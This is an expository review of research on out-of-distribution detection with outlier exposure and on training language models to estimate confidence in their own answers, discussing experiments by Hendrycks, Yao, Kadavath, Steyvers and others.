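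Real images also fail if they aren't varied enough. A CIFAR-100 classifier that used CIFAR-10 pictures as its example outliers hardly improved. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as the much larger number they normally used, so a shortage of images can't explain CIFAR-10's failure. The more likely reason is that it has only ten classes, although its pictures may also have been unsuitable in some other way.

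They then varied the number of classes among the example outliers. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of CIFAR-100's classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Example outliers | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| Web pictures | 90.5% |

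Ten CIFAR-100 classes gave about three-fifths of the gain from the web pictures, and the benefit of adding more levelled off after 30, so modest variety was enough for much of the improvement. The comparison doesn't separate variety from the number of images, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and using more classes normally means using more images. CIFAR-100 is also a usual test set for CIFAR-10. If it stayed in the test, some of the gain came from overlap between the example outliers and the test outliers.

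For text, the source of the outlier examples mattered less than their preparation. Replacing the Wikipedia sentences with books from Project Gutenberg raised the AUROC for film reviews from 89.3% to 90.1%. But making the outlier texts more like the known ones improved detection significantly. Otherwise, the network could satisfy the penalty by using a superficial cue to tell the two apart, and learn nothing useful about other outliers.

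The benefit of using closer outliers is limited, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the example outliers that the classifier found most difficult, it got better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise.

### A proof about wider sets of outliers

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer varied outliers. It treats a detector as a function that labels each input as known or outlier. It calls one set of example outliers more diverse than another if it contains every class in the other set and at least one more.

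Their proof starts from an upper limit on the detector's error in use. The limit is a sum of several terms, including the error on the training data and a measure of how complex the network is. Only one term depends on the variety of the outliers:

$$\sup_{h\,\in\,\mathcal{H}_A}\ \epsilon(h, h^*)$$

Here $A$ is the set of example outliers, and $\mathcal{H}_A$ contains all detectors that do as well as possible on the known inputs and on $A$. The ideal detector for all inputs is $h^*$, and $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs on which two detectors disagree. The term therefore describes the worst detector that training on $A$ couldn't rule out.

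If a set $B$ contains all of $A$ and more, a detector has to pass a stricter test to belong to $\mathcal{H}_B$ than to $\mathcal{H}_A$. Every detector in $\mathcal{H}_B$ is therefore also in $\mathcal{H}_A$, so the worst detector in $\mathcal{H}_B$ can't be worse than the worst in $\mathcal{H}_A$, and the upper limit on the error falls or stays the same.

For example, suppose outliers come in five equally common kinds. A detector trained on one kind could in principle miss the other four, which make up 80% of outliers. After training on two kinds, it could miss at most 60%.

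The proof compares these upper limits and not the detectors' actual errors. In the example, a detector trained on one kind might catch all five, or a detector trained on two might catch only those two. Real networks often do much better than the worst case, as the house-number classifier did with emojis.

The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The wider set contains the whole of the narrower one. The proof can't compare ten breeds of dog with ten unrelated objects.
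- The network is flexible enough for one detector to be best on both the example outliers and all the others. Yao and colleagues rely on a theorem that networks of this kind can approximate any suitable function.
- Training succeeds, so the errors on known inputs and example outliers are small in both cases.

If a developer has a fixed number of images, adding classes leaves fewer images of each, so the first and third assumptions may not hold. In that case, experiments are more informative than the proof.

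### Variety with the number of outliers held constant

Yao and colleagues ran such an experiment, the best test here of variety in outlier exposure. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with outlier images from ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, shrunk and cropped to CIFAR size. The test outliers came from six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes.

In the first part, they kept all 1,000 classes and cut the number of images in steps to 10% of the original 1.28 million. Detection stayed about the same. In the second part, they kept the total at 10% and cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 100, so that each remaining class had about ten times as many images. Detection got much worse with every training method they tried.

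The first result agrees with the finding that 50,000 web pictures can be enough. The second separates variety from size, which the comparison of 10, 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes may not have done. However, the benefit leveled off at different points in the two experiments, with Hendrycks and colleagues seeing little gain beyond 30 or 50 classes. The experiments used different known and test images, so there may be no single number of classes that is always enough.

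#### Blending outliers

Yao and colleagues also tried to increase variety without collecting more images. Their method, diverseMix, blends pairs of example outliers and tends to give more weight to the one the classifier is currently worse at rejecting, which is more likely to be new to it. They assume a blend of two classes belongs to neither, so blending adds new kinds of outlier.

On CIFAR-100, FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted as known) was 16.3% with unblended outliers, 12.6% with ordinary random blending and 8.5% with diverseMix. Adding noise to the outliers raised it to 19.9%, and covering parts of them raised it to 19.1%, which suggests that changes in appearance alone add little useful variety. The evidence on colour changes is unclear because the paper reports 24.4% for them in one table and 14.5% in another.

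Blending probably increases variety, but it also changes how difficult the examples are. diverseMix does better than random blending because it concentrates on outliers the classifier hasn't yet learned to reject, so its advantage isn't entirely due to variety.

#### Larger pictures

The benefits were smaller on full-size photographs. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as example outliers. Training with these examples lowered the share of near outliers that the classifier accepted as known from 70.4% to 59.1%. The share for far outliers, which included plants, animals and textures, stayed at about 55%, although AUROC rose slightly, from 88.8% to 90.5%.

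This is almost the reverse of the CIFAR-100 results in the 2018 study, where exposure helped with noise and scenes but not with CIFAR-10 pictures. A set can have many classes and still lack the kind of variety a test requires. The 800 ImageNet classes cover a wide range of objects, but they all come from one source, so they apparently taught the classifier more about similar photographs than about textures.

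DiverseMix lowered the share for far outliers to 48.6%. It had almost no effect on near ones beyond that of ordinary exposure.

### Two kinds of noise

In *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) claim that more diverse artificial outliers also improve detection. They train the classifier to put these outliers in one extra class, rather than using the outlier exposure penalty.

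To test their claim, they made outliers from CIFAR-10 pictures by adding Gaussian or speckle noise. They measured diversity at 1.71 for the Gaussian outliers and 2.16 for the speckled ones. The classifier's average AUROC over six test sets was 93.8% after training on the Gaussian outliers and 98.6% after training on the speckled ones.

This is weak evidence because it compares only two kinds of noise, and they differ in more than measured diversity. Any of the other differences could have produced the same result. The Gaussian outliers also seem to have barely improved AUROC, since MSP reached 93.5% with the same type of network and no example outliers.

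A second comparison covers three ways of making outliers. Patching two pictures together gave a diversity of 2.30 and an AUROC of 98.6%. Corrupting pictures with noise, blur, fog and similar effects gave 2.68 and 97.4%. Doing both gave 3.40 and 99.6%. The most diverse source had the highest AUROC, but the second most diverse had the lowest. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also report that the classifier was more uncertain about outliers from the more diverse sources, so diversity wasn't the only difference between the sources.

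The results of their full method conflict with the earlier conclusion that real outliers work better than artificial ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, they report an average AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 86.0% for outlier exposure with web pictures. But the test sets were quite easy. With another network, the method's AUROC was 98.5% on the usual sets but 86.9% on ImageNet-O.

Li and colleagues show how an extra class can fail when its examples are few and lack variety. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

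Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also measured calibration on known images alone. On CIFAR-100, their method had a calibration error of 15.4 points, compared with 19.6 for an ordinary network after temperature scaling. The 19.6 is surprisingly high, since Guo and colleagues got 1.26 points after temperature scaling on the same dataset. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether training on outliers improves calibration on known images.

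### The cost for unusual but valid inputs

Li and colleagues tested how outlier exposure affects a classifier on inputs it should still classify. They trained two 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with outlier exposure. The outliers were small ImageNet pictures that OpenOOD v1.5 provides for this purpose.

Training classifiers to be unsure on example outliers improved their detection of new classes on most test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the example outliers. It also reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%.

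The loss itself suggests why. Let $q(x)$ be how common an input $x$ is among the known training inputs and $o(x)$ how common it is among the example outliers. The predictions that minimise the outlier exposure loss are

$$p_y(x) = \frac{q(x)\,q(y \mid x) + \lambda\,o(x)/K}{q(x) + \lambda\,o(x)}$$

where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ among known inputs like $x$. This is a weighted average of the correct prediction and a uniform one, much like the average that NatPN uses. The more typical an input is of the outliers, the closer the prediction gets to uniform.

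With ten classes and $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the best confidence for a blurred photograph that certainly shows a dog depends on how common such pictures are among the known inputs and the outliers. It is 97.8% if they are 20 times as common among the known inputs, 70% if they are equally common in both, and 18.2% if they are 20 times as common among the outliers.

In all three cases "dog" is still the most likely class, so lower confidence alone wouldn't reduce accuracy. But if such pictures appear among the outliers and never among the known inputs, $q(x)$ is zero and the best prediction is exactly uniform. Training then rewards the network for ignoring whatever identifies the dog. Most inputs never appear in training, so a real network has to generalise from similar ones, and the same thing can happen with sketches or foggy photographs that only share some features with the outliers.

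A more varied set of outliers may reduce accuracy further, because it covers more of the styles and settings in which a valid object could appear. Li and colleagues used only one set of outliers, so they can't show whether a narrower set would have reduced accuracy less.

The theory of Yao and colleagues leaves out this drawback because it counts every input outside the space of known inputs as an outlier. In practice, example outliers may include known objects. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their ImageNet classes overlap with the CIFAR classes. They cropped the pictures at random so that such objects were unlikely to remain visible, but any that did would train the classifier to be unsure about a valid input.

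Hebbalaguppe and colleagues count it as a success when a classifier rejects valid classes in new styles. They tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on dogs and horses from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the classifier rejected 78.5% of the dogs and 73.3% of the horses. An ordinary classifier with MSP rejected 37.7% and 24.1%. CIFAR-10 has classes for both animals, so a user who wants them labelled would count these rejections as errors. ODIN, which used no example outliers in training, rejected 71.1% of the dogs and 52.9% of the horses, so training on outliers isn't the only cause.

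It is also unclear how much outlier exposure reduces accuracy on ordinary known images. Li and colleagues report a significant loss. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and fell to 4.26% when they applied the penalty from the start of training. Yao and colleagues also found that accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a point with the standard penalty. The studies used different training recipes and outlier sets, and neither of the latter two measured accuracy under covariate shift.

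Lower confidence could still improve calibration under covariate shift, because ordinary classifiers tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar but valid inputs, as they were on unseen breeds and ages. Li and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration for the shifted pictures, so this remains untested. The formula also suggests that adding labelled pictures in varied styles to the known training data would limit the harm, because it would raise $q(x)$ for those styles and keep the best predictions for them further from uniform.

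## Language models trained to judge their own answers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about inputs outside its classes. Most questions a language model receives, by contrast, have a correct answer, and the risk is that it confidently gives a wrong one. Developers can train the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Diversity here means the range of questions used in that training.

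A language model already assigns a probability to every word it writes, but these probabilities are a poor guide to whether a free-text answer is correct. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" may both answer a question correctly, so the probability is split between them. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones with the same meaning. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that even when corrected for length, the probabilities generally failed to predict whether open-ended answers were right.

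### Correctness as a label

The alternative is to grade a collection of the model's answers and train a classifier with two classes, right and wrong. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the classifier gives a probability $q$ that the answer is right, the loss for that answer is

$$-c\log q-(1-c)\log(1-q)$$

Suppose the model answers the same question 30 times and is right 20 times. If $q$ is its estimate of the probability that it is right, the total loss is $-20\log q-10\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=2/3$. Training therefore pushes the estimate towards the model's success rate on the question.

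The classifier can be a small network that takes a frozen language model's last-layer features as input. Developers can also train the two together, or have the language model give its estimate by choosing between "yes" and "no" or by writing a number.

Kapoor and colleagues compared several of these designs on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, a small network trained on frozen features beat methods that use no training. Open-ended questions required changing the language model's features too. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods.

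They trained on roughly 20,000 examples from 16 datasets, tested mainly on exam questions in 57 subjects, and report that the confidence estimates carry over to new types of question. This shows that confidence training on a broad mixture can transfer, but showing that the breadth was necessary would require a comparison with a narrow mixture of the same size.

The training recipe matters a great deal here as well. Adding a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones cut the average calibration error from 29.9 to 10.8 points. It raised AUROC by only 1.4 points. (In this section, AUROC is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one.)

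### Trivia alone or four tasks

An earlier study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), did compare narrow with broad confidence training. It used models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic and distinguishes two estimates. P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct, which it gives by judging the answer true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly.

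To train P(IK), the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times, labelled the question "know" for each correct answer and "don't know" for each wrong one, and fine-tuned the whole model together with an added output. One version was trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Another was also trained on arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

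The table compares the two versions of the largest model. The Brier score here is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and estimating 50% for every question would give a score of 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.4% | 87.3% | 0.151 | 0.145 |
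| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 60.6% | 85.3% | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 62.4% | 75.2% | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on TriviaQA alone, the model's estimates separated the sums it got right from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 92.8%. But the estimates were poorly calibrated, so the Brier score was far above the 0.042 of the version trained on broader data. On LAMBADA, the model trained only on TriviaQA gave low estimates to nearly everything and did worse than a constant estimate of 50% would have. It was mostly underconfident outside TriviaQA, unlike the image classifiers that Li and Hoiem tested on breeds and ages missing from the training data.

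The large improvements on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python come from training on those tasks, so they show the benefit of including a task in the training data. AUROC rose by 13 points on GSM8K, the only task new to both versions, which is evidence that broader training helps with unfamiliar tasks. The Brier score is less informative there because the model got most of the problems wrong. If it could solve only one problem in ten, for instance, an estimate of 10% for every problem would score 0.09 without separating the problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

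Calibration on GSM8K also improved, but the errors shifted from mostly underconfidence in the narrow version to overconfidence in the broad one. A developer who uses the estimate to decide which answers to show might prefer underconfidence, which withholds good answers but lets fewer bad ones through.

The gain on GSM8K may owe more to the added arithmetic task than to variety, because arithmetic is much closer to maths problems than trivia is. The three extra tasks probably also enlarged the training set. Repeating the comparison with trivia, LAMBADA and Python, but no arithmetic, would help show how much of the gain comes from arithmetic.

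#### Difficulty or self-knowledge

P(IK) could reflect how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability and different pre-training data. Each predicted its own success only slightly better than the other's. Kapoor and colleagues later found that capable models readily learn to predict whether other models' answers are right, without access to those models' internals.

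If confidence training mostly teaches a model which questions are hard, the range of subjects in the training data should matter a lot, because learning that questions about obscure museums are hard doesn't help the model judge its answer to an arithmetic problem. If the model instead learns to use an internal signal of its own uncertainty that works across subjects, the training data could be less varied.

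### Confidence as a written number

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. Before training, both models wrote values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for almost every answer.

The training targets came from the models' own consistency:

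1. The model answers a question ten times. Its consistency $s$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
2. The researchers look up $a(s)$, how often the most common answer is right across all questions with that consistency.
3. The target confidence is $a(s)$ plus a random number between −0.05 and 0.05, which discourages the model from memorising a few fixed values.

The lookup matters because the models often repeat the same wrong answer. In the paper's example, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw consistency instead, its calibration error on new questions from the training datasets was 23 to 40 points, compared with 4 to 8 points with the lookup. The error before confidence training was 41 to 75 points, so the lookup accounts for about half of the improvement. The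 lookup hardly changed AUROC.

The training questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-PRO, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 academic fields. Accuracy stayed about the same on average, so better answers can't explain the better calibration.

#### One confidence task or two

The main experiment varied the kind of judgement the model had to make. Besides writing a number for one answer, the model could learn to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Steyvers and colleagues built these pairs from the same pool of training questions, so the comparisons didn't add any subjects.

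They then tested the written confidences on three datasets not used in confidence training: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The table gives calibration error in points, with GPT-4.1-mini first and Llama second.

| Confidence training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 8 | 23 / 27 | 33 / 34 |
| Comparisons only | 13 / 15 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 32 |
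| Written numbers only | 18 / 18 | 18 / 9 | 20 / 8 |
| Both | 13 / 18 | 15 / 5 | 15 / 3 |

Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks instead of written numbers alone lowered its error from 18 to 15 points on medical questions and from 20 to 15 on legal ones. Across all three collections, the error fell by an average of 4 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 3 for Llama, and AUROC rose by 3 points for both models.

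Training on comparisons alone barely improved the written numbers, and training on written numbers didn't improve the comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two judgements as separate skills unless it is trained on both together, in which case it may develop a partly shared estimate of its uncertainty. The sharing went only one way for Llama, whose comparisons agreed less well with its consistency after joint training than after training on comparisons alone.

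Joint training also gave the models more examples, and the study describes no control that used equally many examples of one task. Some of the 3 or 4 points could therefore come from the extra examples. Even if all of them come from variety, the variety was in the form of the judgement, so the result does not show whether training on more subjects would help.

Both models were better calibrated on TruthfulQA before training than after it, probably because of how the researchers chose the training questions. They removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which left sets that the models mostly got wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was right on only 21% of the GSM8K test questions and 30% of the MMLU-PRO ones, but on about 80% of TruthfulQA. Training on hard questions may have taught it to state confidences that were too low for easier ones. The same selection also makes the calibration errors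 before training look worse than they would on an ordinary mix of questions.

#### One subject or three

The study's supplementary results are relevant to the range of subjects. Steyvers and colleagues also trained each model on written confidences for one dataset and tested it on the other two. The table shows calibration error in points, again with GPT-4.1-mini first.

| Training questions | MMLU-PRO | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
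|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 / 54 | 75 / 66 | 41 / 27 |
| MMLU-PRO | 5 / 6 | 16 / 33 | 4 / 8 |
| GSM8K | 8 / 20 | 4 / 4 | 10 / 19 |
| TriviaQA | 20 / 32 | 38 / 51 | 8 / 11 |
| All three | 4 / 6 | 6 / 5 | 8 / 8 |

Training on any one dataset improved calibration on the others, but training on trivia helped little with maths, as in 2022. GPT-4.1-mini's error of 38 points is partly due to a fall in its accuracy on GSM8K, from 21% to 6%, after this training. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was 44%, and the error would have been about 23 points at its old accuracy. Llama kept nearly all of its accuracy but still had an error of 51 points.

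The range of subjects in a dataset doesn't explain how well it transferred. TriviaQA covers history, science, sport and entertainment, while GSM8K contains only school maths, yet training on GSM8K prepared both models better for MMLU-PRO. The TriviaQA training set had 800 questions, while the others had 2,000 each. The models also got more of the trivia right, so they may have learned to state too much confidence on harder questions.

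A model trained on all three datasets did well on all three, but its training set included questions like those in each test, so this result again reflects coverage. It does show that a model can learn to estimate its confidence on several subjects at once without doing much worse on any of them.

Steyvers and colleagues trained models to pick which of two questions they answered more consistently, and argue that training on several subjects transfers better. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on one dataset, its success on the other two changed by between −3 and +2 points. After training on all three, its success on misconception, medical and legal questions rose by 3 to 9 points. The difference was similar for Llama. This suggests that training on broader subjects helps, but the models trained on one dataset and those trained on all three were tested on different questions, and the combined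 training set had more pairs. A fairer test would hold out one dataset and compare training on one of the others with training on both, using the same total number of questions.

### From TriviaQA to similar questions

Training on TriviaQA alone sometimes transfers well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, studied conversations in which a user disputes the model's answer. When they sent persuasive objections to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its calibration error rose by 10 to 20 points between the first and second replies. The model often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one and became more confident in the wrong one.

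Their remedy is a small network that reads the frozen model's features and predicts whether the current answer is right. They group the answers at each turn of the conversation by raw confidence, and train the network to predict the accuracy of each answer's group. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, its calibration error for the Llama model was between 2 and 7 points in the first two turns.

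They then trained the network only on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ, a set of science questions, and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of Google search queries. They report that the change of dataset made only a marginal difference and that the network still clearly beat Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the raw confidence using two fitted numbers. They conclude that the network had learned to recognise the model's confidence in facts rather than the peculiarities of trivia.

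However, the two test sets closely resemble TriviaQA. All three ask for short factual answers, and the simulated users drew their objections from the same set of messages. Kadavath and colleagues found poor transfer from trivia to code and to filling in missing words, and Steyvers and colleagues found poor transfer to maths. Zhang and colleagues didn't test transfer between such different tasks in this experiment.

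NQ was still a meaningful change in one respect, because the Llama model's raw confidence had a first-turn calibration error of 24 points on NQ, compared with 6 on TriviaQA. Leaving that confidence uncorrected would have failed. A network that corrects it without any training on NQ must have learned something more general than the right confidence level for trivia. The result suggests that one good dataset may be enough for a developer whose users ask factual questions, because a network trained on trivia does almost as well as one trained on the target questions, which leaves little for broader training to improve.

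### Fine-tuning for another purpose

Developers more often fine-tune a language model to do a task than to judge its answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests how fine-tuning for a task affects the calibration of 12 ready-made confidence scores, which are based on the probabilities of the model's words, the disagreement among several outputs, or both. It covers six models and three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about a passage (SQuAD), and grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Calibration got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in the other 104. The paper concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted.

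"Calibration" in this paper means the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. The ratio is 1 if rejecting the least confident outputs first removes the worst ones first, and 0 if the order is no better than random. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so the results don't show how calibration error changes.

The near-even split is also misleading. Some of the scores, such as entropy, are high when the model is unsure, and the paper doesn't reverse them. For BART, a small older model, fine-tuning on translation raised the ratio for average word probability by 0.209 and lowered it for average entropy by 0.208. Both scores became more useful, but the paper counts the first change as an improvement and the second as a deterioration.

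Average word probability avoids this problem, because a high value always means more confidence. By the paper's figures, its ranking improved after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and got worse in 5. Four of those 5 were on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, where the losses were large.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* is more convincing in its analysis of individual outputs. On SQuAD, between 36% and 47% of outputs gained confidence from one training epoch to the next without improving in quality. Chen and colleagues had seen the same in text classifiers, whose confidence kept rising after accuracy levelled off. Developers who have trained a model to judge its answers should therefore check its confidence again after any later fine-tuning. The paper tests only ready-made confidence scores, so it doesn't show how well confidence learned through training would survive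 that fine-tuning.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar questions

*Confident in a Confidence Score* also finds that, on SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence rises slightly with an input's similarity to the training data. The score therefore mixes how likely the answer is to be right with how familiar the question is, and a user may want to know either. A model can have low confidence on a familiar kind of question, such as the birthplace of a minor medieval king, or correctly answer an unfamiliar kind, such as an easy sum in an odd format.

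All the AUROCs in this section measure how well a classifier separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well it detects unfamiliar questions. A maths problem is new to a classifier trained on trivia, but it has a correct answer, which the language model may be able to give. In the terms used for image classifiers, the change from trivia to maths is a covariate shift, and the maths problem isn't an outlier.

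The LAMBADA result shows that improving calibration can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. The version of P(IK) trained on trivia gave low estimates to almost all of these passages. Those estimates would have been useful as a warning that the task was unfamiliar, but they underestimated how often the model could answer correctly, since it could complete many of the passages. Training on LAMBADA corrected the estimates but would have removed most of the warning. Broader confidence training may therefore make the same score worse at flagging new kinds of question, much as adding a class to a classifier turns former outliers into known inputs.

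P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, can also rise when the prompt includes helpful information. Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the model had been trained only on questions without added text. Partial solutions to maths problems also raised P(IK), more consistently in the version trained on four tasks. Incorrect solutions raised it somewhat too.

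Questions without a correct answer are the closest equivalent to true outliers. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one of the options in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. MetaMedQA includes some questions about fictional medical cases, for which the right response is "I don't know". Steyvers and colleagues report results only for MetaMedQA as a whole, so the improvement on medical questions could have come entirely from ordinary cases. Scoring the fictional cases separately, after confidence training on one subject and on several, would show whether broader training helps a model identify questions that have no answer.
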